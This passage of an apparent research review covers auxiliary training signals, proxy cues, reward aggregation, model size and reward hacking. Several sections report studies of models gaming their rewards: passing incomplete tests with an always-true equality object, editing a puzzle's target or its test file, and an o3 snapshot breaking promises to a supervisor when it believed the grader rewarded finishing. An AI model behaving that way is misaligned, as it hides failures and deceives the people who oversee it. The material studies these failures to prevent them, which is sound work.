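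Lowering the weight on the length reward worked poorly. On the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

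Under that condition, if the proxy gives the right answer to a question and the intended cue gives a wrong one, the signal doesn't reward following the intended cue, so no weight on the signal can help there. GDPO also discards information about the size of score differences. If four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 on a signal, it scales that 0.01 difference to the same size as a difference between 0 and 1, which could turn a judge's small errors into non-negligible updates.

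### Giving the task reward priority

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, want to guarantee that an auxiliary reward never overrules the main one. Their method also normalizes the two rewards separately, but combines them by different rules depending on whether they agree. If the task advantage A_task and the signal's advantage A_sig have the same sign, it adds them as usual, with a weight α on the signal. If they have opposite signs, it uses

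A = A_task × [1 − tanh(α |A_sig| / |A_task|)]

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the bracket shrinks the task advantage but never changes its sign. This is what happens with task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, a signal for the first and third answers, and α = 2, before a final normalization:

| Answer | Task advantage | Signal advantage | Ordinary sum | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
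| Right, follows the signal | +1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Right, does not | +1 | −1 | −1 | +0.04 |
| Wrong, follows the signal | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.04 |
| Wrong, does not | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

The ordinary sum makes a wrong answer more likely and a right one less likely. The priority rule ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and Yuan and colleagues prove that the final normalization preserves this order.

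They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a length limit of 8,000 tokens, and separately on tool use with a reward for making few calls.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Within length limit | Tool-use accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 84.2% | 1.40 |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 86.9% | 0.25 |
| Priority rule | 59.9% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 0.33 |

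The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, some of them small. More than 40% of the priority rule's lead over GRPO comes from the 2024 AIME, where it solved 21 of 30 problems and GRPO solved 14. GDPO was no more accurate than GRPO here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The guarantee protects the task reward, whichever cue that reward favours. If the answers that follow the proxy are right and those that follow the intended cue are wrong, the rule shrinks all four task advantages by the same factor, and the final normalization restores them to +1 and −1. The signal has no effect at any α, so the threshold on such questions is infinite. But when the task reward is the same for every answer, only the signal is left, and α cancels just as λ did because the GRPO version normalizes within the group again.

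Designers could instead give the auxiliary signal priority over the task reward. Yuan and colleagues did something similar in a test where a safety reward took priority over helpfulness. For cues, that would mean accepting whatever loss of task reward the intended cue causes.

### When gradients conflict

When the signal is an auxiliary loss, its conflict with the reward shows up in the gradients. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves it fastest. Let g_R be the gradient of the reward and g_S that of the signal, both written so that following them is an improvement. The update then follows g_R + λ g_S, and for a small step

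change in reward ∝ |g_R|² + λ (g_R · g_S)

The dot product g_R · g_S is negative when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. In a network with two parameters, let g_R be (1, 0) and g_S be (−0.5, 1), so that the dot product is −0.5. With λ = 1 the update is (0.5, 1), and reward improves half as fast as it would alone. Both reward and signal improve when λ is between 0.4 and 2. Above that range the reward gets worse, and below it the signal gets worse because the reward gradient's effect on the signal outweighs that of the signal's own gradient.

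That range changes during training because g_R shrinks as a policy approaches its highest reward. If g_R falls to (0.1, 0) while g_S stays the same, the largest λ that still allows the reward to improve drops from 2 to 0.2, so a weight that was harmless early in training can later keep the reward from improving.

The two goals can be compatible even when their gradients conflict. Some policy may do well on both, although no small step towards it in the shared layers improves both at once. One possible remedy is to remove the part of g_S that points against g_R, which would leave (0, 1) in this example. That again gives the reward priority, so it would also protect a proxy that earns reward.

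Signals can also agree on an answer as a whole but conflict on parts of it. An answer might begin with a careful reading of the image and end with a needless search. GRPO assigns a single advantage to each answer, so it cannot treat the two parts differently. Yuan and colleagues' version for PPO trains the critic to estimate the two rewards separately and applies their priority rule to each token. In an ablation on mathematics, ordinary PPO reached 54.5%, the separate estimates raised this to 55.7%, and the rule raised it to 61.1%. Even then, the gradients can conflict when the advantages agree, because every token's update changes the same parameters.

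### Earning the signal without the cue

The threshold also rises if the proxy policy finds a way to score better on the signal. Suppose it keeps its reward of 0.95 and raises its signal score from 0.2 to 0.6 without relying on the intended cue any more. λ* then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and at a signal score of 0.7 no weight is enough. Raising λ can help, but it also increases how much a policy gains from finding such a trick.

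Image captioning provides an example with measurements, though without a planted cue. Ye, Saveris and colleagues compared models that earlier projects had trained with different rewards. One of these, CapRL, rewards captions that help a second model answer questions about the image. Training with CapRL raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on that kind of test from 70.0% to 82.6%, but the model's captions became three times as long, and its score in a comparison of overall caption quality fell from −34.0 to −50.6.

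The paper's own method combines three rewards, two of which a model could exploit by changing the length of its captions. It could mention more of what is in the reference caption by writing at great length, or make a larger share of its statements correct by saying very little. The method therefore withholds the third reward, for good language, when a caption is much longer or shorter than the reference. With all three rewards, the same base model reached 75.0% on the question test and −3.8 in the quality comparison.

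Rewards for describing an image correctly have similar gaps, as with the repetition in *Perception-R1* or a caption that contains the answer. Each signal measures something that usually accompanies use of the intended cue, but the model can produce it without using the cue. A monitor that scores a model's written reasoning can have the same problem. Designers therefore need a conflict test, because the signal's own score cannot show whether the model uses the intended cue.

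### When the policy tracks the grader

A more general way to satisfy any signal is to work out what the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs, will reward. In the numerical example, a policy that did this perfectly could earn 0.95 on the task and 0.7 on the signal. Its total of 0.95 + 0.7λ exceeds the intended policy's 0.90 + 0.7λ by 0.05 for every weight λ.

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, studied this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They argue that adding more varied training cases, the usual remedy when a policy learns a proxy, may fail here. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards also earns high reward in the new cases, so training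 does not penalize it.

The same fact makes the tendency hard to measure, since a model that serves its developers and one that serves the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader and developers differ is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents described what the grader and another party preferred, but never how an AI model behaved.

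They trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Including the second party matters, because a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the resulting measure as

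grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party does

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, they trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly indicated which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had. They also tested the method on models that Redwood Research, a separate group, had trained until they cheated on coding tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

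The main experiment used four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested three coding style choices with no right answer, where the grader's preference conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late snapshot in all three conflicts. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The growth varied across task sets, and the gap between grader and user probably shrank on one of them.

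The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
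|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the other snapshot when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. Anyone who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

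Another possible explanation is that the late snapshot simply used the documents more. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, even when Højmark and colleagues compared responses of similar length. When they kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap on coding style still grew, but very few responses from the early snapshot remained. They have not yet set the grader against another authority on code, such as Python's official style guide. Doing so would test whether the late snapshot just thinks more about coding standards.

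The evidence that the grader gap grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The run did not test auxiliary signals, so it does not show whether adding one would have slowed that growth or given the model one more thing to predict about its grader.

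## Model size, freedom to change, and skill

The auxiliary weight a policy needs depends on how much reward it gives up by following the intended cue, which differs between models. Researchers often attribute such differences to "capacity", which can mean the number of parameters in the network, how freely training may change them, or how skilled the model already is at the task.

Model size, freedom to change, and skill could each strengthen or weaken the protection an auxiliary signal gives. A network with more parameters may detect the intended cue more accurately, so that it loses less reward by following it. It may also be able to satisfy the auxiliary signal on the training examples while relying on the proxy everywhere else. Freedom to change allows training to either correct or introduce bad habits. A skilled policy has less need for shortcuts, but it can also find them more easily.

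### Larger networks and rare exceptions

The classic result on parameter count comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which used two image classification datasets that each contain a proxy for the label. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and most blond people in the data are women. Waterbirds on land and blond men are rare.

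To protect the exceptions, the researchers used a reweighted loss:

reweighted loss = average over examples of (1 / p_g) × loss

Here p_g is the share of training examples in the example's group, such as blond men. Every group then counts equally, regardless of size. This is a form of cue supervision, because someone has to label the proxy in every training image.

They then trained models of increasing size and recorded each model's error rate on the group it handled worst. For CelebA, they widened the network. For Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of a frozen network's features and increased the number of combinations.

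| Dataset and model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide enough to fit every training image | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit every training image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew, so anyone choosing by average error would have picked a large model. Without the reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, which means the larger models had lost the benefit of the signal.

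Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorization. Suppose that the proxy is easy to read and fits 950 of 1,000 training images. The intended cue is harder to read, and the model reads it correctly in 90% of images. To get every image right, a model has to memorize 50 images if it follows the proxy and 100 if it follows the intended cue. A large network can do either, so both solutions can reach zero training error. The reweighted loss then no longer favours the intended cue, and training tends towards the solution that needs less memorizing.

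They prove a version of this for linear classifiers, where gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that separate the training data. With n training examples, of which n_min are exceptions, the squared size of the weights is

using only the proxy: at most a + b × n_min

using only the intended cue: at least c × n

where a, b and c are constants. If exceptions are rare and the proxy is much less noisy than the intended cue, the proxy needs smaller weights. In one such setting, with about one exception in 2,000 examples, a large enough classifier gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. A classifier with no room to memorize gets less than a quarter wrong.

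This account also suggests when larger models should stop doing worse. If the model in the example could detect the intended cue in 98% of images, it would have to memorize only 20 images, fewer than if it relied on the proxy. In simulations, larger models stopped doing worse on the worst group when the proxy was less informative or the groups were equally large.

Deleting most of the ordinary images has a similar effect. If only 50 of the 950 remain, a network that uses the proxy must still memorize 50 images, but one that uses the intended cue must memorize only 10. On CelebA, the researchers kept 3.4% of the images to make all groups the same size. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with reweighting. Average error was about the same, and larger networks now did better on the worst group.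 The group labels protected large models when used to choose which images to keep, but not when used only to weight the loss.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining can make the intended cue easier to extract before a model trains on the task. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language models of many sizes without reweighting. Increasing model size never clearly hurt worst-group performance. On Waterbirds and a language task, larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones, while larger models trained from scratch did no worse. These experiments used no protective signal that could weaken, so they do not contradict the earlier result.

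LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, combined pretrained models of 3.4 to 101 million parameters with class balancing, which evens out how often each answer, such as blond or not blond, appears in training without using labels for the proxy. Larger models generally did better on the worst group when the balancing method suited the data, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted the training data perfectly and up to 40 points among models that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse.

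The best method depended on where the exceptions were. Discarding surplus images from the larger class helped on CelebA, where the main exceptions, blond men, belong to the smaller class. On Waterbirds, it removed many of the few images of landbirds over water, and worst-group accuracy fell. The effect of model size can therefore reverse with a detail of the training method. The largest of these models is about one seventieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter language model, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

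### Weights that wear off

A model large enough to fit all its training data can also lose the benefit of reweighting by training for longer. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting mistakes on one animal up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weighting changed how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings had no detectable effect. A language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning showed the same pattern.

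Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical account of this fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments with consistent results.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a broader result. ("ERM" is ordinary training on the average loss.) Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. With squared error, each training step changes the parameters θ to

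θ − η Σ q_i (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i

where η is the step size, q_i the weight on example i, f(x_i) the model's prediction for input x_i, and y_i the correct value. Whatever the weights are, the step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one setting of the parameters that such steps can reach fits every example. The weights change the route to that setting but not the setting itself.

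Zhai and colleagues extend the proof to very wide neural networks and to example weights that change during training, as long as each weight settles at a value above zero. Regularization, a penalty that keeps parameters small, can change the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably. The proof covers only methods that reweight examples. It does not cover Ross and colleagues' penalty on marked pixels, which can still differ between two networks that both classify every training image correctly.

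When LaBonte and colleagues gave the smaller class more weight or showed it more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on a set of online comments rose and then collapsed, ending no higher than without balancing. They believe the models overfitted to the few exceptions in the smaller class, which training had repeated or weighted far more than other examples.

### Keeping a model from fitting everything

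Limiting how closely a model fits its training data can restore the protection. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks of a fixed size to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst. They compared this with ordinary training under the usual settings, under a regularization penalty about 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong, and under early stopping. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

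| Limit on training | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, worst-group loss | CelebA, ordinary loss | CelebA, worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The limits made ordinary training worse. A model that cannot fit every example will get some wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those are the rare ones. Training with the worst-group loss shifts some of the errors to other groups. Average accuracy was then about 1 to 4 points lower than with ordinary training under the usual settings.

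Limiting how much a model can change can therefore keep the signal effective, but does not by itself make the model rely on the intended cue. The limit also has to suit the model. When a model was trained on a language task with the worst-group loss, early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while a stronger penalty did not help.

### Updates along trusted directions

In reinforcement learning, designers can also restrict the directions in which the parameters move. Deng, Huang and colleagues (May 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained the model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. The true reward, used only for evaluation, was the model's score on problems without the loophole.

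Their method begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, it splits the resulting change into separate directions, ordered by size, and keeps the largest K. K is the rank of the permitted update. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the K trusted directions, and Λ weights them by their size in the clean training, with weights that sum to 1. The update drops any part of the gradient outside these directions. This restricts only how the update can change a matrix's output, so the update can still respond to any feature of the matrix's input, including the loophole.

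Without the restriction, the training reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps as the model learned to use the loophole. With K = 1, the reward did not reach that level in 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the model did not use the loophole until about step 200. The table gives the true reward. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Training | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
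|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that a higher rank allows more learning but weakens the protection. The training reward clearly shows the weaker protection, but it is unclear whether learning improves. With at most 1,498 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 0.013, and the highest true rewards with K = 1 and K = 10 differ by only 0.019. The published batch settings imply that two epochs take about 190 steps, so the table stops just before the higher-rank models started to use the loophole.

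It is also unclear whether the trusted directions matter or whether any equally tight restriction would work, because the study has no control with random directions. Two other ways of stabilizing training, which penalize large gradients or favour solutions that tolerate small parameter changes, delayed the hacking only a little, but neither limits the rank of the update. The method needs clean training data, and the evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model.

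Ordinary fine-tuning provides some evidence that direction matters. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three language models on classification tasks, then deleted the smallest directions from the change made by fine-tuning. On the online comments, this shrank the accuracy gap caused by the proxy up to fivefold and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Neither deleting other directions nor limiting the rank during training accounted for the improvement, so at least in this case, a low rank was not enough to remove the shortcut.

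Designers can restrict change further by training only a model's output layer. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation, includes a small comparison of this approach with full fine-tuning. It measured reliance on a shortcut feature directly, by removing or altering the feature and counting how often the predicted label changed. On one dataset, a fully fine-tuned Qwen model changed 11% of its labels, while a version with only its output layer trained on that task changed none. Reliance was low in most of the other models too, so the restriction had little to prevent.

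### Learning how the tests work

More skilled models can be better at exploiting a faulty reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train language models to solve programming problems. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, but the test set was incomplete and had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object whose equality check always returns true. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests but close to zero on a complete set.

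They also measured how well a model understood the loopholes. They showed it programs known to be hacks and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. The last column gives the share of these programs for which two judge models rated all three answers as clear and specific.

| Qwen2.5 model | Hack rate after training | Understanding of loopholes |
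|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, Qwen, OLMo and Llama, all had hack rates of 45 to 50%. Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as a threshold in model size.

However, the larger models in this comparison are also more skilled. The hack rate counts all of a model's programs, so a model that seldom writes working code will also seldom produce a working hack. Every model had the same training budget, and the smallest might have started hacking with more training. Understanding alone is not enough to produce a high hack rate. The 8B instruction-tuned Llama had the highest understanding score, 82%, but hacked in only 48% of cases, less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

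During training, the 14B model came to understand the task and its loopholes before sustained hacking began around step 164. It could clearly judge whether a program was correct by about step 27, predict the tests' verdict by step 47 and explain loopholes by step 103. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The model's temporary improvement at the real task did not keep it from switching to the loopholes.

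At about step 180, the researchers replaced the faulty reward with one based on the complete tests. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the understanding score barely changed. When they restored the faulty reward 80 steps later, the hack rate reached 25% within 22 steps, because the model had kept the skill while the corrected reward stopped it from using it.

### Countdown-Code

A size threshold is harder to see in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where models must combine some numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, or by changing the puzzle or the test. One model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failures, it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

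Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the 3B model, did not.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as large, hardly ever cheated. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

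The smaller models' resistance could be overcome. When trained on a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 5 to 20% of which contained cheating, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time. The comparison also mixes size with freedom to change, because the researchers trained all the parameters of the 3B and 4B models but only small added matrices of rank 128 in the 7B and 8B models. The larger models therefore cheated more in some cases even though the rank of their updates was more tightly limited.

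In the two models that cheated without prior fine-tuning, cheating rose sharply when their progress on the real puzzles levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheating replaced an ability they already had, and they solved fewer puzzles as they cheated more.

The study also tested a mixed reward on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A real solution earned 1, a successful cheat 1 − p, and a failure 0. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and h the chance that a cheat succeeds. Honest attempts then earn more on average if

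q > h × (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 − q/h

If cheating always works and q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the penalty needed falls from 0.6 to 0.4. But if the model also gets better at cheating, so that h rises from 0.5 to 1 as q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the penalty needed rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Greater skill can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether it helps more with the shortcut or with the task. On a puzzle that the model cannot solve, cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at any p below 1.

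In the experiment, penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The model kept improving at the real puzzles. Higher penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Strict instructions not to cheat suppressed cheating faster, but the model stopped solving puzzles. The researchers tried the penalties on only one model, so they did not measure how the penalty needed changes with model size or skill.

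### The same signal at different sizes

No published study appears to have trained policies of several sizes with the same auxiliary signal and then given each a conflict test. The closest comparisons vary policy size while keeping a reward or its grader fixed.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained vision-language models of up to 32 billion parameters on safety questions about images. One reward design scored only the outcome, while the other also took the answer into account. At 32 billion parameters, the "worse rate" (lower is better) was 54.9% with the outcome-only reward and 26.4% with the answer-aware reward. Increasing model size reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it under either design, and larger models benefited more from the answer-aware reward.

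In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), size gave no such protection. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and the same weak grader checked their answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger graders gave the larger policies higher scores. But among the criteria that the weak grader newly credited during training, the panel rejected a growing share, a sign that the policies were exploiting the weak grader. That share grew at a similar rate at all three sizes.

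Comparisons between finished models are even less informative, because they differ in much more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, therefore draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from them. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. That difference comes from training, not the number of parameters.

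It is therefore unclear whether larger policies need a stronger auxiliary signal or will eventually need none. Ye and colleagues found that a 3B model lost some of its ability to locate points while a 7B model did not, and Yang and colleagues found that a needless habit formed only for the tool the agent had learned to use well. Both findings are compatible with either view.

Under GRPO, the same λ acts more strongly on a model that answers more questions correctly, so holding λ fixed across sizes would not settle the question either. A fair test would need to try several values of λ at each size, compare policies at equal accuracy as well as after equal training, and find the smallest λ at which each policy follows the intended cue when the cues conflict.

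## Timing, order and later training

Comparing values of λ usually assumes each stays fixed throughout training. But a signal might be needed only while a habit is forming, or its effect might disappear once developers remove it.

### A penalty for ignoring frame order

Xu's *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (June 2026) tracked a shortcut over the course of training. Xu used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer questions about videos. The intended cue was the order of events, and the proxy was anything else that gave the answer, such as the wording of the question or a single frame.

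The model answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with the same frames in random order. Its reward was

reward = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × f − λ × h

Here a is 1 if the answer to the original video is correct, f is 1 if the answer has the required format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and shuffling does not change it. A well-formatted answer therefore earns:

| Answer to the original video | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
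|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes when the frames are shuffled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, stays the same | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Xu measured the shortcut with 640 five-option questions about the order or progression of events, taken from a different source than the training questions. The shortcut score is the share of answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled. A model that guessed at random on the shuffled videos would score about 0.2.

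Without the penalty, the score stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 until step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by step 24. In a second run with another random seed, it rose to 0.90 over the same steps. Xu describes the model before this rise as genuinely sensitive to the video, but even then shuffling left three quarters of its answers unchanged, so the model already had the habit that suddenly strengthened after step 16.

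The penalty lowered the final score to 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 2.

### Watching more or answering worse

Accuracy on the same questions also fell, from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 2. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated accuracy, and that the penalty removed this inflation but left the answers that were based on the video. As evidence, Xu notes that accuracy fell by 0.27, less than the 0.43 fall in the shortcut score.

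The published averages allow a closer look, because they also include how often answers were both correct and unchanged. The other three rows follow by subtraction:

| Original video | After shuffling | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same answer | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Correct | Different answer | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong | Same answer | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong | Different answer | 5% | 19% | 35% |

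Most of the fall in the shortcut score came from wrong answers that change with frame order, which rose by 30 points. Correct answers that depend on the order rose by 13 points.

This fits a rival explanation, that the penalty also applies to correct answers that do not need frame order. The unpenalized model answered 78% of the questions correctly even with the frames shuffled, so most of them can be answered without knowing the order. A model that watches the whole video carefully would still be penalized on those questions.

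The penalty can even reward mistakes. Suppose a model cannot use frame order, and its answers to the two videos are each independently correct with probability p. If the answers are in the right format, its average reward is 0.9p + 0.1 − λp². This is highest at p = 0.45 when λ = 1, and at p = 0.225 when λ = 2, so a model that starts above those values can raise its average reward by becoming less accurate. A model could also avoid the penalty by detecting that a video jumps around and changing its answer only then, without working out the order of events.

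A better test would edit each video so that a different option becomes correct, and count how often the model chooses it. Ye and colleagues' paired plots worked this way.

### The same penalty before and after onset

The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu took three snapshots of the unpenalized model, from before, during and after the onset, and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1. Starting before the onset brought the shortcut score down to 0.60. Starting during the onset brought it to between 0.74 and 0.78. When the penalty started after the onset, the score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88.

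One possible reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages. Once the shortcut is well established, more groups will consist entirely of correct answers that shuffling does not change. At λ = 1, all the answers in such a group earn 0, so every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect. Before the onset, answers vary more, so rewards are more likely to differ within a group and the penalty can influence training. The study does not test this explanation.

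In the run that had λ = 1 from the beginning, the shortcut score still rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67 within 150 steps. Starting early therefore did not keep the shortcut from forming, but the shortcut could still weaken under the same penalty once it had formed. The late intervention might also have worked if it had run for more than 50 steps.

Xu tested one model with one type of penalty and ran each penalized condition only once. The results are good evidence that timing can matter, but the critical steps could be quite different for another model.

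### What an agent learned first

Brown and Young studied the effect of order more systematically, with agents that learned one or two goals in a maze. Each goal was an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps. The main comparison covered 12 agents trained on one goal and 96 trained on two goals in sequence.

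They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the others.

Three patterns stood out in the agents with two stages of training:

- Earlier values persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
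- A feature that both goals shared became more valuable than if it had appeared only in the second goal.
- An existing value blocked new ones. An agent that had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape came to value crosses much less after training on a red cross than an agent trained only on the red cross.

### A model with two features per goal

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a few numbers that determine how much the agent values each feature. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its features, and when the object is the only one in the maze, the agent goes to it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

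Training raises the goal's value until it reaches a target T. Without such a target, the value would keep growing, so the model includes a term that favours some randomness. In the simplest version, where features do not affect one another, each stage changes the value of each of the goal's features by

change in v_i = (T − v_goal) × k_i / (k_1 + k_2)

where v_goal is the goal's value at the start of the stage, and k_i is the salience of feature i, meaning how readily the network learns it.

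If T is 1, every feature starts at 0 and all features are equally salient, the results are:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds only another 0.5, which red and cross share equally. The agent therefore values crosses half as much as if it had trained only on the red cross. The value of red has increased, and the value of diamond has not changed.

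Psychologists call this effect blocking. Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food. The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning explains this similarly. In the model, what an animal learns about each cue depends on the difference between the outcome and what all the cues together predict.

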